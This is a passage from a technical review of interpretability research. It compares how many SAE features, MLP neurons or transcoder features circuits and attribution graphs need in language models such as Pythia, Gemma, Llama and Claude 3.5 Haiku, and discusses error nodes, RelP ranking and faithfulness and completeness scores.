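A second removal experiment compares features and neurons at equal counts. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that the classifiers could rely on gender instead of profession. On balanced data, the Pythia classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and the profession only 61.9%. Removing the 55 circuit features that contributed most to the gender signal brought these figures to 54.3%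 and 88.5%. Removing the 55 neurons that contributed most brought them only to 73.2% and 75.5%. In Gemma, removing 43 features cut the match with gender from 81.9% to 53.7%, while removing 43 neurons left it at 84.3%. The neurons most responsible for the gender signal also helped to identify the profession, so removing them also removed information about profession.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the agreement experiment on Pythia-70M with three of the four sentence types. They ranked nodes with their own method, RelP, which replaces the raw gradient with a more stable quantity, and again needed about 100 features for most of the behaviour and roughly 1,500 neurons for half of it. So the gap between features and neurons doesn't seem to result from using integrated gradients. But this only tests the ranking method, since the model, SAEs and definition of a neuron were unchanged.

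### What counted as a neuron

The definition of a neuron matters a lot in this comparison, because the baseline units are mostly output coordinates. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work did not use MLP neurons as the baseline. The next section covers their rerun with those neurons.

A simple calculation shows how much using output coordinates as the baseline could favour features. Suppose one randomly oriented direction in Pythia's residual stream carries the subject's number. A single feature node aligned with it captures the whole effect. The coordinates share the effect in proportion to the squares of the direction's entries, so recovering half of it takes about 64 of the 512 coordinates, and 90% takes about 228. In Gemma's wider stream, recovering half takes about 286.

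Real residual streams aren't perfectly random in this sense, and the calculation covers only one site at one token. Still, it gives a ratio of dozens or hundreds to one without assuming superposition. It assumes only that the direction doesn't line up with an axis, as expected in a stream without a privileged basis. The result therefore shows that SAE features are a far better basis than arbitrary coordinates, but it can't show that they are better than units in a privileged basis.

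### Which parts of the curve the numbers cover

The faithfulness scores also leave out the first third of each circuit. In Pythia-70M, the test starts at layer 2 and leaves earlier layers unchanged. This is because early parts of a model tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences use different nouns from the training sentences. For example, a feature that detects "managers" in the training set doesn't help with a test sentence about secretaries.

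Excluding the early layers is a sensible way to keep a circuit's size from depending on which words the examples happen to use, but it removes the part of the model where using features may save the fewest parts. If early features respond to single words, a circuit that covers many nouns needs many of them, while the same few hundred coordinates are used for every word. Including the early layers would raise the counts of both features and coordinates, and probably narrow the ratio between them.

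The headline figures also cover only about half of the behaviour, so they leave out the tail, which consists of the nodes needed for the rest. Marks and colleagues plot larger circuits too, but they don't state how many features it takes to reach 90% or 95%. At most, their numbers support the claim that features make the steep early part of the curve steeper.

### What the error nodes contribute

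The feature circuits in the headline comparison include error nodes, each counted as one node. In Pythia, each error node holds 512 numbers, so three hold 1,536, slightly more than the whole neuron circuit that explains half the behaviour. In Gemma, 22 error nodes from the residual stream hold more numbers than the 50,000-neuron circuit. A small circuit could also include most of the error nodes, since the tested layers of Pythia have only 12 at each token position, or 72 for a six-token sentence. Many of them probably clear the threshold early, because each collects the effect of everything its dictionary missed at that point.

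Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupts the model and lowers the maximum faithfulness a circuit can reach, however many features it includes. Removing only the error nodes of the attention and MLP layers does less harm. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found the same pattern in their rerun.

The quality checks on the Pythia dictionaries help explain the difference. The last column shows how much the model's average loss on ordinary text rises when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the true activation at one site.

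| Site | Active features per token | Variance missed | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 127–215 | 8–17% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP outputs | 5–160 | 1–15% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 54–108 | 4–15% | 0.24–0.58 |

The residual stream SAEs miss no more of the variance than the others, yet their errors harm the model's performance at least four times as much as those of the attention SAEs. An error in the residual stream affects everything the model has computed so far at that position, while an attention or MLP error affects only what one layer adds to the stream. These measurements come from replacing one site at a time, whereas the curves without error nodes show the effect of removing the errors at every tested layer together.

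Error nodes are still worth keeping in the graph because they and the features add up to the real model, so the estimated effects describe that model rather than a damaged copy. Marks and colleagues argue that this is a principled way to separate the part of a behaviour that features may explain from the part that the SAEs have not yet captured. They also designed the method with better dictionaries in mind. In the 2024 preprint, they observe that circuits from better SAEs put a smaller share of the total effect on error nodes, and they suggest using that share to measure an SAE's quality.

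These reasons justify including error nodes in the graph, but not counting each one as equal to a feature. The curves without errors are more informative about compression, and they show that a substantial part of the behaviour in Pythia-70M passes through the residual stream errors. A later section examines whether those errors contain a few missing features or many small contributions.

### Circuits small enough to read

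A circuit of several hundred nodes is still a lot to interpret by hand, so for their case study of agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until the circuits were manageable, while keeping faithfulness above 0.2. The resulting circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and both had a faithfulness of 0.21.

A faithfulness of 0.21 with 86 nodes seems inconsistent with the claim that about 100 nodes explain most of Pythia's behaviour. This is most likely because the 100-node figure is an average over four sentence types. A sentence with a relative clause has more token positions than "The parents", and the same feature at two positions counts as two nodes, so sentences of this type probably need a larger circuit than average.

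The small circuits are intelligible. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs in general. Others detect the start and end of the relative clause and help move the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model uses it. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a plural noun phrase but switch off on a singular noun inside it. The circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases share more than 85% of their features in each model, which suggests the models handle the two structures in much the same way.

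Human raters also found the features easier to understand than the neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, the 30 features with the largest effects on this task in Pythia scored 62.3 on average, compared with 30.2 for the 30 most important neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, who may be better at this than most people. This advantage would be a reason to prefer features even if the circuits were the same size. But nobody could interpret the error nodes this way, and Marks and colleagues labelled them by their position in the graph or left them unlabelled.

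The readable circuits therefore account for about a fifth of the behaviour, as measured by faithfulness. The case study's explanation of how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects may be correct for the nodes it covers, but most of the behaviour depends on nodes it left out.

### Feature circuits from regression

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces CircuitLasso and applies the same two scores to the circuits it finds. CircuitLasso uses linear regression, without interventions or gradients through the model. It records the feature activations on a set of sentences, then predicts each layer's features from those of the layer before. A penalty on the size of the coefficients pushes most of them towards zero, and the large ones that remain are the circuit's edges. A final regression predicts the answer from the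 last layer's features.

Yin and colleagues tested their method on GPT-2 small, using SAEs with 32,768 features per layer and the task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. When they ablated features in the model itself, their circuits had about the same faithfulness and complement faithfulness as those found by Marks and colleagues' method. For this comparison, they removed the error nodes and the attention and MLP features from the older method's circuits, leaving only residual stream features. Small feature circuits again explained a substantial part of the behaviour, this time without error nodes.

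That makes it less likely that the small size of feature circuits is a quirk of one selection method. It doesn't show that feature circuits need fewer parts than neuron circuits, because the experiment has no neuron circuit. The scores also come from the sentences used to fit the regression, whereas Marks and colleagues tested on new ones. This could matter, since the final regression was right on 95.7% of the training sentences but only 72.8% of the test sentences, close to the roughly 70% it would score by calling every sentence grammatical.

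Yin and colleagues also removed single edges and reported that a small set of them governs the prediction. But they removed these edges from the regression, not from GPT-2, so the result describes how the regression works.

Their circuits suggest that node counts for features can be too high. A feature for words ending in "-self" appears in layer 12, and similar features appear in each of the previous four layers. Counting by layer gives five nodes, although they may all carry the same information. The cross-layer transcoder is meant to remove this kind of repetition.

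Their final regression also spreads its weight over thousands of features, so there may be a tail among the features themselves. Yin and colleagues think a few features dominate, because 82% of the coefficients are below 0.01 and the top five are all above 10. However, about 4,600 features (14%) have coefficients of at least 0.41, and the top five make up only 0.6% of the coefficients' total absolute value of about 9,258. A large coefficient doesn't necessarily mean a large effect, since the feature may hardly ever be active, and overfitting probably inflated many of the coefficients.

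## Subject-verb agreement again, with the neurons inside the MLP

Arora and colleagues (ICML 2026) reran the agreement benchmark on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a 4,096-dimensional residual stream and 14,336 MLP neurons in each layer. They kept the sentence types and both scores, but used MLP neurons instead of output coordinates as their main neuron baseline and ranked nodes with RelP as well as integrated gradients. With both changes, the neuron circuits were about as small as the feature circuits.

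### What the nonlinearity does to the axes

Llama uses a gated version of the MLP layer:

h = SiLU(W_gate u) ⊙ (W_up u), MLP(u) = W_down h

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as z grows. If a neuron's gate value is far below zero, SiLU maps it close to zero, so the neuron's activation is also close to zero.

These operations treat each entry of h separately, which makes the neurons a privileged basis. For example, ReLU, a simpler activation function, turns the vector (3, −3) into (3, 0). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that the same vector lies along one of them, its coordinates become (4.24, 0). ReLU then leaves it unchanged, so in the old axes it is still (3, −3). Because rotating the axes changes what the layer computes, training can favor weights that line up useful distinctions with the layer's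 own axes. For instance, a neuron can stay near zero on most inputs and switch on under one condition.

Output coordinates have no such advantage. Each active neuron adds a multiple of its own column of W_down to the stream, and that column generally has nonzero entries in all 4,096 coordinates. If a single neuron carries the subject's number, it counts as one node in the neuron basis. But if its column points in a random direction, recovering half of its effect takes about 500 output coordinates, by the calculation in the previous section.

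The measured difference is of a similar order. Arora and colleagues ranked components by integrated gradients in both cases and found that circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. The comparison is clean because both faithfulness curves have the same end points. W_down is linear, so setting every neuron in a layer to its mean has exactly the same effect as setting every output coordinate to its mean.

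Neuron scores are also more spread out than output-coordinate scores and have more outliers, which a small circuit requires. The top-ranked neurons are spread fairly evenly across the model's layers, whereas the top-ranked output coordinates are mostly in the last two. Still, circuits of neurons ranked by integrated gradients had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

### How RelP ranks the neurons

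Integrated gradients averages gradients over several points, but its scores can still be noisy in deep models. RelP (relevance patching) instead removes most of the nonlinearity from the gradient calculation. Rezaei Jafari et al. and Arora et al. developed it concurrently from an older technique, layer-wise relevance propagation.

RelP runs the model normally on a prompt, then computes gradients while holding some quantities at their values from that run. Before each layer, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, and RelP treats the divisor as a constant. It does the same with the sigmoid inside SiLU, so SiLU becomes multiplication by a fixed number. It also freezes the attention patterns, so each head computes a fixed weighted sum of what it reads from earlier tokens.

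After this, the only nonlinearity left is the product in the gated MLP, which needs a correction. Suppose the frozen sigmoid is 0.5 and the two branches compute 2u and 3u from a single input u. Then h = 0.5 × 2u × 3u = 3u². At u = 1, h is 3 and the gradient is 6, so multiplying input by gradient gives the input an attribution of 6, twice the value of h. This doubling happens at every gated layer, so a path through ten of them would be overcounted by a factor of 1,024. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each product, which keeps the total attribution the same from layer to layer.

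The score of a neuron v is then

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · ∂m/∂v

where x is the original sentence, x′ is the same sentence with the subject's number changed, and the gradient is the modified one. The whole calculation takes one backward pass, against ten for integrated gradients in this study.

Freezing the attention patterns gives too low a score to neurons that matter because they change a head's attention pattern. But the modified gradients affect only the ranking. Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the unmodified model, where leaving out important neurons would lower faithfulness.

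RelP's advantage over attribution patching depends on the units. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the Mary-and-John task, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, while ordinary attribution patching had almost none. On the circuit track of the MIB benchmark, whose nodes are whole heads and MLP layers, Arora and colleagues found that RelP averaged 0.08 on Llama 3.1 8B (lower is better), the same as plain edge attribution patching.

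### About 200 neurons

With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and complement faithfulness, averaged over the four sentence types. The model has roughly 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position. Because both scores are near ideal, they cover most of the curve, including the part where the original comparison, whose circuits accounted for about half the behaviour, provided little data.

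RelP also improved the circuits of output coordinates and, slightly, those of SAE features on MLP outputs, but it improved the circuits of MLP neurons enough to close the remaining gap. The change of units probably matters more than the change of ranking, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had already used RelP with output coordinates in Pythia-70M and still needed about 1,500 of them to account for half the behaviour.

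The features in this comparison came from Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs, in the version with dictionaries eight times as wide as the stream, or 32,768 features per layer. This is more than twice the number of neurons. Arora and colleagues also included error nodes in the feature circuits whenever their scores passed the threshold, and one such node at an MLP output contains 4,096 numbers. Both choices favour the features, so a tie is a good result for neurons, which leave no reconstruction error. One reason for the tie may be that many learned features are close copies of single neurons, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found.

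However, the figure of 200 covers only the MLP layers. The test averages out the other MLP neurons but leaves the attention heads working, much as Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers in place when they counted heads. The baseline m(∅) also has working attention, so the score excludes anything the heads can do without information from the MLPs. Marks and colleagues put attention, MLP and residual stream nodes in a single circuit, so their node counts are not directly comparable with this one.

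The advantage of MLP neurons doesn't depend on having matched pairs of sentences. In a second test, closer to ordinary use, Arora and colleagues found circuits from the original sentences alone, measuring each activation from zero instead of from its value in the paired sentence. MLP neurons gave considerably smaller circuits than the other bases, and RelP reduced them further. The results were similar when they set ablated nodes to zero instead of to their means.

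An appendix reports the same paired test on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma-2-2B, switching from output coordinates to MLP neurons again made circuits about 100 times smaller. Marks and colleagues had needed about 50,000 neurons against 500 features in this model, so a hundredfold reduction would account for the entire difference. The comparison with SAEs is less definite. The appendix describes neurons as approaching SAE performance or competitive with it, and gives no node counts. Quadrupling the dictionary to about 65,000 features did not significantly change the size of the feature circuits.

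### Many more connections than neurons

The connections between neurons far outnumber the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, which can have up to 500,000 edges between them on one sentence. They scored each edge by how much of the output's attribution passes from the earlier neuron to the later one, kept the strongest edges, and dropped any neuron left without incoming or outgoing edges. The best of their three scoring methods was a version of RelP that blocks gradients through the MLP layers between the two neurons, so the score measures only the direct effect of one on the other.

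Getting above 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 edges. That is a fifth of the 500,000 candidates (the paper reports 10%), or an average of 100 edges per neuron if all 1,000 remain. A circuit with few nodes can therefore still have many edges, and someone who wants to know how the neurons work together has to study the edges too.

The true tail may be shorter than this, because 200 neurons form at most 19,900 pairs. If 200 neurons are enough, a circuit that keeps every edge between them does better than the 100,000-edge circuit with a fifth as many edges. The edge scores come from unpaired data, though, which may require more neurons. The test, as the paper describes it, also ablates only the neurons that have dropped out and doesn't cut individual edges between those that remain. The 100,000 figure thus mainly measures how far down the edge ranking one must go to keep enough of the right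 neurons.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Agreement is a simple grammatical task, so Arora and colleagues also traced a few other tasks in the chat version of the model. The main one uses 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Researchers at Anthropic had used cross-layer transcoder features to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the state before the capital in this example. Arora and colleagues tested whether they could find the same steps using neurons.

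For the Dallas question, they first excluded 12 neurons by hand because these were active on every dataset and at many token positions. They then kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of the sum of the five highest logits. This left 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that match the groups in the Anthropic study: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

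They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the labels. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. Scaling a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the dataset's 50 questions.

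These experiments are good evidence that the 23 neurons affect the answer in the way their labels suggest, but much weaker evidence that the circuit is small. Arora and colleagues report no faithfulness score for the 23 neurons or for the 257, so we don't know how much of the behaviour depends on the other 234 or on neurons below the threshold. Choosing neurons for their meaningful descriptions also guarantees a readable circuit, even if the other neurons are hard to interpret.

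Some of the remaining neurons are hard to interpret. In another test, the model added two numbers between 0 and 99, and Arora and colleagues looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the sum. They found a good one for each of the ten digits. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 separates them from other sums almost perfectly, but its automatically generated description is about the word "and" before lists, so a person reading the descriptions would have missed its role in addition.

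For agreement across a prepositional phrase, the scores are also spread over many neurons. An appendix lists the 100 highest-scoring nodes of a 500-node circuit, apparently ranked by integrated gradients. The top node scores 0.516, the tenth 0.197 and the hundredth 0.033, and the top ten account for only about 31% of the combined absolute score of all 100. Many of the nodes make sense for the task. One neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages, and another tends to fire before forms of "be".

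Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automatically sorts a circuit's neurons into groups and writes a description of each group. This leaves a person with fewer items to read, but the circuit still has the same number of neurons.

The evidence in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* supports a narrower claim than its title. On subject-verb agreement, circuits of MLP neurons are about as small as circuits of features from the SAEs available for the same models. It is unclear whether this holds for harder behaviours, because the paper reports no faithfulness curves or SAE baseline for its other tasks.

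### Finding a concept instead of a circuit

The MIB benchmark offers a broader comparison, but the relevant track is separate from its circuit track and tests whether a method can find the part of a vector that holds a given concept. One task concerns the continent, country and language of a city. If a method has found the part that holds the continent of Paris, replacing it with the same part from a prompt about a city in Asia should change the model's answer about the continent but not its answers about the country or language.

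Mueller and colleagues used the same method to learn which units to swap, choosing from either the plain coordinates of a vector or the features of an SAE trained on it. Another method learned its own directions in the space, with the concept as supervision. The table shows the percentage of swaps that had the intended effect in Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers.

| Concept | Learned directions | Coordinates | SAE features |
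|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a multiple-choice question about colour | 95 | 84 | 73 |
| Answer to a school science question | 88 | 82 | 70 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 66 | 64 |
| Carried digit in two-digit addition | 31 | 33 | 32 |

SAE features did no better than coordinates on any of these, and clearly worse on the first two. None of the methods worked for the carried digit, which this model may not represent. Learned directions did best on the other three, so the coordinates aren't the ideal units either. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, describes substantial later gains on this track from nonlinear ways of dividing up the vector.

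This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the original agreement experiment, where features beat coordinates by a wide margin, because the benchmark's score for this track doesn't depend on how many units the method swaps. Spreading a concept over 500 coordinates doesn't lower the score, but it would add 500 nodes to a circuit. The benchmark is therefore a reason to doubt that SAE features match the concepts researchers look for, but it provides little evidence about the length of the tail. It also doesn't test MLP neurons, since its coordinates are those of the residual stream and attention outputs.

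### Models trained to be sparse

All these comparisons look for good units in a model that is already trained. Training can also change how many units a behaviour needs, as Elimadi showed for edges with an adversarially trained copy of GPT-2 small. Arora and colleagues suggest that recent architectures may already favour sparse MLP neurons and that gated layers may be one cause, but they didn't test this.

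In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models directly for sparsity. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places. The researchers trained the models on Python code and, for each of 20 simple tasks, searched for the smallest circuit that reached a given loss.

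Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same loss on its training data. The ratio was roughly the same at every task loss the circuits had to reach. In both models, more accurate circuits needed more edges, so sparse training appears to shrink the steep part and the tail of the curve of edges against task loss by a similar factor, without removing the tail.

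The simplest circuits are small enough to follow completely. One model uses 12 nodes and 9 edges to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. In more complicated tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes.

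These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the method to reach frontier models. A LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), replicates the main results but presents evidence that the small circuits don't match the computation the model performs.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, restricted activations instead of weights. Their five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer but lets only the eight most active ones through at each token. On 15 test prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to give the right next word at least 95% of its original probability, and 14 of the prompts needed no more than 50. These counts are low largely because the model was designed to be sparse. A ten-token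 prompt activates at most 400 neuron nodes in the entire model, which leaves little room for a long tail of neurons with small effects. The paper used dense models to compare how readable the neurons were, but it doesn't report how many neurons those models needed on the same test.

Another experiment is more informative about where tails come from. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers, which had 8,192, and recorded which dense neurons were active when a given sparse neuron was. On average, about 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with one sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity of one dense neuron. As the theory of superposition predicts, squeezing many units into fewer neurons turned one node into about 20. But these numbers measure which neurons are active together,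 not how much each contributes to the output, so a circuit in the dense layer could need more or fewer than 20 nodes to replace one sparse neuron.

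## Attribution graphs in an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the agreement experiments, researchers rank a model's parts by their average effect over many sentences, then test the top ones by ablating the rest. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a different method, which traces how a model produces one token on one prompt. It uses the features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) as its units and builds an attribution graph with separate nodes for reconstruction error. Researchers can therefore measure how much of the traced computation runs through features and how much starts in the error nodes.

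### A copy of the model built from features

The first step is to train the CLT. Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ^ℓ − y^ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ^ℓ‖ · aᵢ^ℓ)

where y^ℓ is the true MLP output at layer ℓ, ŷ^ℓ and aᵢ^ℓ are the reconstruction and the feature activations as before, and ‖Wᵢ^ℓ‖ is the combined length of all the vectors that feature i writes. The constants λ and c set the strength and shape of the penalty. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, so the second term works roughly as a count of active features.

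Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest ones fit as follows, with the error averaged over layers.

| Model | Features in the CLT | Active features per token (L0) | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has three times as many features as the 18-layer model's and uses nearly three times as many per token, but its error is almost twice as large.

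The second step is to replace the MLP layers with the CLT, creating a *replacement model*. The attention layers run as usual. Errors now build up, because the features at each layer read a residual stream that earlier errors have already changed. With the largest CLT, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues took these prompts from random snippets of ordinary text, keeping only those where the original model's prediction was correct but less than 80% confident, to leave out "boring" tokens. Agreement on unfiltered text would probably be higher, since much of it is easy to predict.

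The replacement model disagrees with the original half the time, which makes it a poor basis for explaining the original. The third step therefore builds a *local* replacement model for one prompt. At every layer and position, it adds a vector that corrects the CLT's error. Like RelP, it also fixes the attention patterns and normalising divisors at their values on that prompt. The local model then matches the original exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output.

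### Edges, influence and pruning

The graph for a prompt has four kinds of node: input tokens, active features, errors and possible output tokens. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

edge(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s → t) adds up all the linear routes by which the output of s can reach the input of t. Some routes go straight along the residual stream and others pass through attention heads. With attention and normalisation frozen, the total input to a feature is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. If a feature with activation 3 has a weight of 0.5 to a later one, it contributes 1.5 to that feature's input. A feature becomes active when its total input exceeds a learned threshold.

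In one of the paper's examples, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features that promote the matching initial in the right position, and these feed into features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which a graph with frozen attention cannot show.

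A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the next step is to work out which nodes matter. The influence matrix from the first section, B = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, does this by summing all the paths between two nodes. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 70% of its input from a token and 30% from another error node. The token's influence on the output is then 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the two errors have influences of 0.20 and 0.24. When there are several possible outputs, the calculation weights each by its probability. The open-source implementation *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer already hold 95% of the probability.

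Pruning sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones until they account for 80% of the total. It then recomputes the influences and keeps the strongest edges until they account for 98%. A path that passes through five nodes adds to the node total five times, so keeping 80% of that total does not mean that the remaining graph explains 80% of the behaviour. These settings typically reduce the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500, but the graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

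Influence is an estimate of a node's importance. Ameisen and colleagues checked it on 20 prompts by ablating each feature in the original model, with attention patterns frozen there too. Influence predicted the change in the output better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did. For pairs of features, influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating the earlier feature changed the later one. The ranking is informative, but it probably puts some nodes in the wrong order.

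### Two scores for one graph

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, restate the two scores that measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Let I_t be the influence of node t on the output, with the output itself counting as 1, and let e_t be the share of t's input that comes from error nodes. Then

graph completeness = Σ_t I_t (1 − e_t) / Σ_t I_t

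where the sum runs over every node that has inputs. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that starts at an input token and gets there through features only.

In the small example above, the output has an influence of 1 and gets 80% of its input from a feature. The feature has an influence of 0.8 and gets 70% of its input from a token. Completeness is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / 1.8, or about 0.76, and the replacement score is 0.56. Completeness is higher because it counts each well-explained step, even if the trace runs into an error one step earlier, while the replacement score counts only traces that go all the way back to the prompt.

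Ameisen and colleagues compared the CLT for the 18-layer model with a set of per-layer transcoders, which write only to the layer they imitate. Both had 10 million features in total.

| Units | Graph completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

These scores are probably for a single prompt, because in the table both rows link to "representative" graphs for the same prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The averages over 260 prompts appear only in a plot. The paper describes the step from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders as the biggest improvement in those averages, so the example is at least consistent with them.

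The CLT and per-layer transcoders have similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). Path length could explain this, based on a rough calculation that isn't in the paper. If each step has an 80% chance of avoiding an error, a path of n steps avoids all errors with probability 0.80ⁿ. For another prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the paper gives an average path length of 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising the completeness scores to these powers gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores.

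The close fit could be luck, since the lengths and the scores belong to different prompts. But the definitions imply an exact relation that needs only the scores. Imagine tracing backwards from the output and choosing one input at each node, with a probability equal to its share, until the trace reaches a token or an error. If such a trace takes N steps on average, then

1 − replacement score = N × (1 − completeness)

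In the small example, N is 1.8, and 1.8 × 0.244 gives the missing 0.44. For the "telephone" prompt, the relation gives about 2.0 steps with the CLT and 2.9 with per-layer transcoders. These numbers are lower than the path lengths for the Copenhagen prompt partly because they include traces that end early at an error. The CLT's advantage on the "telephone" prompt comes almost entirely from shorter chains, because the error's share at any single step is nearly the same for both kinds of transcoder.

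The chains are shorter because many features in a per-layer graph repeat each other. In many models, the residual stream grows exponentially in size from layer to layer, so information becomes relatively weaker unless later layers keep amplifying it. On the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT graph replaces them with layer 1 features that write to all later layers. This removes nodes without increasing the error, although the original model may use some of the removed steps.

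The comparison also holds the number of features equal, but not the number of parameters. In this model, a CLT has roughly nine output vectors per feature, about half the number of layers, while a per-layer transcoder has one. Ameisen and colleagues found that when both kinds were trained with the same amount of compute, CLTs were still better by some measures and about as good by others. Larger dictionaries also raised both graph scores, by large amounts at first and then by less as the dictionaries grew.

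### The neuron baseline

Ameisen and colleagues also built graphs from MLP neurons, the right units to compare with features. However, they first set every neuron with an activation below a cut-off to zero. They chose the cut-off so that the remaining neurons scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as the features of their smallest dictionaries. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons at any cut-off on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. The paper gives the neurons' graph scores only as plots.

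The cut-off makes this a poor test of whether features shorten the tail. Together, the neurons reproduce each MLP output exactly, so a graph that kept them all would have no error nodes and would score 1 on both measures. Setting the weakly active neurons to zero turns their contributions into error, and these neurons may well be much of the tail. The result shows only that neurons active enough to be readable leave more unexplained than features do. Testing whether neurons need more nodes for the same score would require keeping all of them, ranking them by influence and pruning.

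### A measured tail

Pruning one graph at several thresholds gives a curve of completeness against size, like the faithfulness curves for circuits. Ameisen and colleagues give four points on such a curve for a second acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Pruned features count as errors in these scores. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

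| Nodes kept | Graph completeness | Nodes added | Gain per added node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 | 27 | 2.1 points |
| 55 | 0.70 | 28 | 0.43 points |
| 137 | 0.83 | 82 | 0.16 points |
| 236 | 0.87 | 99 | 0.04 points |

The gain per node falls by a factor of about 50 from the first row to the last. The first row's gain per node is somewhat too high, because direct edges from tokens to the output give even a graph without features a score above 0. Feature graphs therefore also have tails of nodes that each add little. The paper's default 55-node graph needs 181 more nodes to reach a score of 0.87.

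The curve is also close to its ceiling. The paper's rule of thumb is that default pruning cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and completeness by about 20%. If the rule holds here, the unpruned graph has roughly 550 nodes and a completeness of 0.88 to 0.90. The 236-node graph already reaches nearly that completeness. Reconstruction error accounts for the last 0.10 or so and sets the ceiling, as in the first section's worked example.

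The tail of 181 nodes matters more by the replacement score, which is stricter than completeness. If traces on this prompt average two steps, as they did with the CLT on the "telephone" prompt, completeness scores of 0.70 and 0.87 correspond to replacement scores of about 0.40 and 0.74. The tail then adds 34 points to the replacement score, compared with 17 to completeness. This estimate is rough because traces get shorter when pruning turns more nodes into errors. Still, a graph can clearly drop many weak features and keep most of its completeness while losing many of the full paths back to the prompt.

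All of this comes from one short, orderly prompt, and the graph includes only features that are active on it. Sometimes a feature matters because it keeps another from becoming active. In Haiku, for instance, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. The suppressed features don't appear in the graph by default, so the node count leaves them out.

### Split features and hand-made groups

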